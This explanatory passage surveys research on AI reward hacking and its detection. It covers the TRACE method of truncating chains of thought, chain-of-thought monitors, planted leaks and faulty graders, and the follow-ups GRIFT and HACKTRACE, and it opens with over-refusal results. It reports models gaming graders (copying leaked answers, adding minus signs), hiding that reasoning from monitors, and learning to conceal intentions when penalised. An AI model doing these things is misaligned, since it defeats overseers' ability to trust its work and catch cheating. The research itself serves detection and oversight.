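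In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), Si, Wang and colleagues instead trained 15 models to write a short reflection on a sensitive request before answering it. After training on reflections written by GPT-4, Llama 2 70B answered 96% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 64% after the same training without reflections. It still refused almost all harmful ones. Wang's paper with Schütze, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), extends the work on refusal directions to other languages.

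### Reward hacking and chain-of-thought monitors

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, the paper from Wang's stay at NYU, is about reward hacking, a fault that training itself can cause. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automatic grader gives the attempt a reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a flaw in the grader or the task instead of doing the task. In one of the paper's examples, coding agents that were supposed to fix a bug found the solution in later versions of the same software.

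Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. A chain-of-thought monitor is a second model that reads this reasoning and flags suspected cheating. It can catch a model that writes "the answer is in the file, so I will copy it". Reward hacking is implicit when the chain of thought doesn't reveal it.

The paper includes a maths problem about a horse that moves like a chess knight, earns carrots for landing on black squares and pays rent for every move. The prompt contained the correct answer, 0, disguised as the problem number. The model calculated a profit of 2 carrots, but then concluded that the rent would always exceed the earnings and answered 0. Its reasoning contains a mistake but never mentions the leaked answer.

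### How TRACE works

TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) relies on the assumption that exploiting a flaw is easier than solving the task, so a model that exploits one should be able to earn the reward after very little reasoning. The length of the reasoning doesn't reliably show whether a model is hacking, because a model can write a full derivation around an answer it already has. In the experiments, length changed in similar ways whether or not a model was hacking.

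The method has five steps:

1. Cut the chain of thought at several points.
2. At each cut, insert the marker that ends the reasoning and force the model to answer.
3. Average the reward. In maths, this is the average over five answers. In code, it is the share of tests that one program passes, or full marks if the program exploits a faulty grader.
4. Plot the average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve. This is the TRACE score.
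5. Compare the score with the model's average score before reinforcement learning. TRACE classifies anything higher as hacking.

The following example is invented. It uses ten answers at each cut.

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.925 |
| Response B | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |

The area is the sum of the four averages of neighbouring rewards, multiplied by 0.25, the distance between cuts. For response A, this is 0.25 × (0.75 + 0.95 + 1 + 1) = 0.925. Both responses earn the full reward at the end, so a grader that checks only final answers can't tell them apart. If the model averaged 0.4 before training, TRACE would flag response A and pass response B.

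The comparison in step 5 assumes that the starting model doesn't hack. If it already copies leaked answers, its average score is too high and TRACE will miss later cases. TRACE can also wrongly flag a model that overthinks, meaning that it keeps writing long after it could have answered an easy question. Its early answers then earn the reward, so its score rises even though it has used no flaw. The paper suggests recalibrating the threshold on questions known to be clean, but leaves this to future work.

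### Experiments with planted flaws

Wang and Joshi, who share first authorship, and their three colleagues trained mainly Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They planted a flaw in each training environment:

| | Leaked answer | Faulty grader |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | The correct answer stands before the question, disguised as a problem number | The grader accepts any negative number |
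| Code | The prompt contains a solution, tells the model not to use it, and asks it to admit any cheating | The grader accepts any program with the keyword "else" |

Because the team had planted the flaws, they could label responses with counterfactual tests, which check whether a response still succeeds without the flaw. For leaks, they replaced the correct answer in the prompt with a wrong one, and labelled the response as hacking if the model succeeded with the correct answer but failed with the wrong one. For faulty graders, they regraded the same response with a working grader.

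These flaws are simpler than those in real training data, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The models were also small and their responses short, with a limit of 1,024 tokens in maths and 600 in code. Reward hacking also occurs in much larger models. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Of the seven agents tested, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked most often, in 76.1% of cases, and Kimi K2.5 least often, in 20.8%. The benchmark does not test whether TRACE would detect this hacking.

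#### Results for the 3-billion-parameter model

The most direct comparison used a 3-billion-parameter model the team had trained on leaked answers. TRACE and a monitor each had to find the hacked responses among responses to questions with and without leaks. The monitor was a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters for maths and one with 32 billion for code. Both methods were again scored by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector.

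In maths, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor, which mostly detected logical errors in the reasoning. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6, far above the monitor's score of less than 0.1 but still too low for reliable detection. A method that found 60% of the hacked responses and was right in 60% of its alarms would get the same score.

#### Flaws in part of the data

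Real training data comes from many sources, and a flaw may affect only one, so the team also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on mixed maths data. They put leaked answers into about 25% of the questions, all from the "Olympiad" part of the dataset. In a separate run, they used the faulty grader for 50% of the questions and reworded their instructions.

The model learned to hack in both cases. Once it did, TRACE's F1 score quickly rose above 0.8, while the monitor's stayed lower. This is better evidence that TRACE is useful in practice than the tests in which every training question had the flaw, although the flaws were still simple.

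#### Faulty graders

With the faulty maths grader, some models solved the problem normally and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. Their reasoning was almost indistinguishable from a non-hacking model's, and the monitor did especially badly on the 3- and 14-billion-parameter models. TRACE detected the hacking because these models also gave negative answers when forced to stop early.

On coding tasks, the smallest model learned to skip the chain of thought when the grader was faulty. The team left this model out of that comparison because neither method works without reasoning to examine.

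#### Finding an unknown flaw

The paper also presents TRACE as a way to discover unknown flaws. The team sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and gave samples from both to a language model, which correctly identified the leaked problem numbers. When the team sorted the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead, the language model didn't find the leak.

The prompt in the paper's appendix weakens the claim of discovery because it tells the language model that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts", which is where the team had put the leak. The experiment suggests that TRACE sorts responses better than the monitor, but it doesn't establish that the procedure would find a flaw without such a clue.

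### When monitors work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is more optimistic about reading the chain of thought in its August 2025 article *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. According to *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, METR argues that even an unfaithful chain of thought contains useful evidence when a model needs to reason in writing to succeed. A model can copy a leaked number without mentioning it, but a complicated exploit may require written steps that a monitor can read.

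An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this. The team made the leaked maths answers harder to use by replacing a number such as 12 with an expression such as 3×3+3. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on leaks that needed zero to three steps of calculation. The harder leaks took longer to learn, but every version of the model eventually earned nearly the full reward. The 72-billion-parameter monitor caught the hacking when the leak required more computation, but missed it with direct leaks and the faulty grader, which the model could exploit without writing anything about them.

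METR's argument is therefore compatible with the case for TRACE, because monitors are useful for exploits that a model has to work out in writing, while TRACE is designed for exploits that don't require this. For complicated exploits, the paper suggests a variant in which the model has to wrap up its reasoning early instead of answering at once, but it reports no test of this variant.

Newer results show how much a monitor depends on what the model writes. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2026) trained models with flawed rewards and used GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor. The monitor's best score for any combination of model and task was 0.34 out of a possible 1. The models either wrote reasoning that appeared to follow the instructions or reduced it to short, uninformative phrases. On coding tasks, the monitor did better when two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b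 and gpt-oss-120b, drafted their solutions in the chain of thought. More capable monitors helped only when the reasoning contained information that predicted the rewarded behaviour.

Short, uninformative reasoning would probably be a problem for TRACE too, because it leaves little to cut.

### Tests and follow-ups in 2026

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, April 2026), which Xinpeng Wang co-wrote, includes the most detailed later test of TRACE and presents a competing method called GRIFT. The first author is Songtao Wang of the University of Alberta. Xinpeng Wang is fourth of seven authors, and Plank is not among them.

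GRIFT calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make a given response more likely, and compresses the result into a "fingerprint". It sorts the fingerprints into two groups. Someone then inspects 16 responses from each group to decide which contains the hacking (in the experiments, strong language models did this). TRACE doesn't need this inspection, so GRIFT has slightly more information.

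GRIFT reached F1 scores of around 80% in code and logic, compared with about 60% for TRACE. Monitors scored about 10% in code and 40% in logic. In maths, TRACE reached at most 53% in the early stages of training, far below the near-perfect result in the original paper. Timing probably explains much of this difference, because the original maths test began only after the hacking model was earning more reward than a model trained without the flaw. Songtao Wang and colleagues also tested earlier stages, when hacking was still emerging. GRIFT's scores, by contrast, fell once more than 90% of the responses were hacked.

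The logic test is also relevant to a limitation described in the original paper. When a question has only a few possible answers, a model can guess, and its chain of thought may contribute little to the answer, so a high TRACE score is harder to interpret. The logic questions were multiple-choice, and although TRACE still did better than the monitor, it made enough errors to support that warning. The labels were also less certain than in maths and code, because GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

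#### Filtering training data

Songtao Wang and colleagues then used each detector to filter training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, collected responses with correct answers, and trained the model further on those the detector rated least suspicious. The table gives accuracy on the real task, in percent.

| | Maths | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
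| More reinforcement learning with the flaw | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Random selection | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Selection by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Selection by GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Training without the flaw | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

TRACE was moderately useful in maths and logic, where it beat random selection by 3.0 and 2.1 points. In code, it did slightly worse than random selection, and both left the model worse than at the start. GRIFT did best in all three areas but recovered only part of the accuracy lost to hacking. The maths and code results are for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, the same small model as in the original paper.

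#### Doing without a grader

TRACE cuts the model's reasoning short and needs a grader to score the early answers. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version without a grader, which instead measures how soon the early answers match the model's own final answer.

Shen and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model 50 school maths problems, each with and without a hint that contained the answer. The typical response settled on its final answer after about 3% of the reasoning with a hint, compared with 73% without one. The main measure separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.878, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they labelled responses by whether the prompt contained a hint, not by whether the model needed it, and the model had not learned reward hacking during training. They describe the method as a complement to TRACE, since settling on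 an answer early isn't direct evidence of reward hacking.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduced a benchmark also called TRACE, which tests how well language models detect reward hacking. It contains 517 human-checked coding records covering 54 kinds of reward hack and is unrelated to Wang's method of cutting off reasoning.

### The authors' views on oversight

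*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* argues that oversight should not depend on ever larger monitors. In its experiments, larger monitors generally did better, but one with 72 billion parameters was not much better than one with 14 billion. Stronger hacking models were also harder to catch because their reasoning was better. The paper predicts that this problem will grow as the monitored models become nearly as capable as their monitors. TRACE avoids the problem by using only the model's own answers and the existing grader, although it has to generate extra answers at every cut.

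The experiments support the concern about monitors more strongly than the claim that TRACE will scale. The largest model trained to hack had 14 billion parameters, and every monitor in the main tests was larger.

The authors also warn against penalising responses with high TRACE scores during training. They expect that this would teach models to hack in ways that earn the reward only after the full chain of thought, keeping the score low while the hacking continues. They did not test this prediction, but base it on an earlier finding by OpenAI researchers that models learned to hide their intentions when training penalised what a monitor saw in their reasoning.

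*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that penalising a detector's score doesn't always have this effect. The researchers trained a detector on the internal states of Qwen3-8B as it wrote code. With strong penalties based on this detector, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The detector remained accurate as the model changed, and the model still produced correct solutions without cheating.

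A model might learn to evade one detector more easily than the other, because HACKTRACE reads internal states while TRACE measures how early a model can earn its reward. Jiang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models learned to evade detectors that read their internal states. The five authors' prediction about TRACE is therefore still unsettled, but HACKTRACE is evidence against extending it to every detector.
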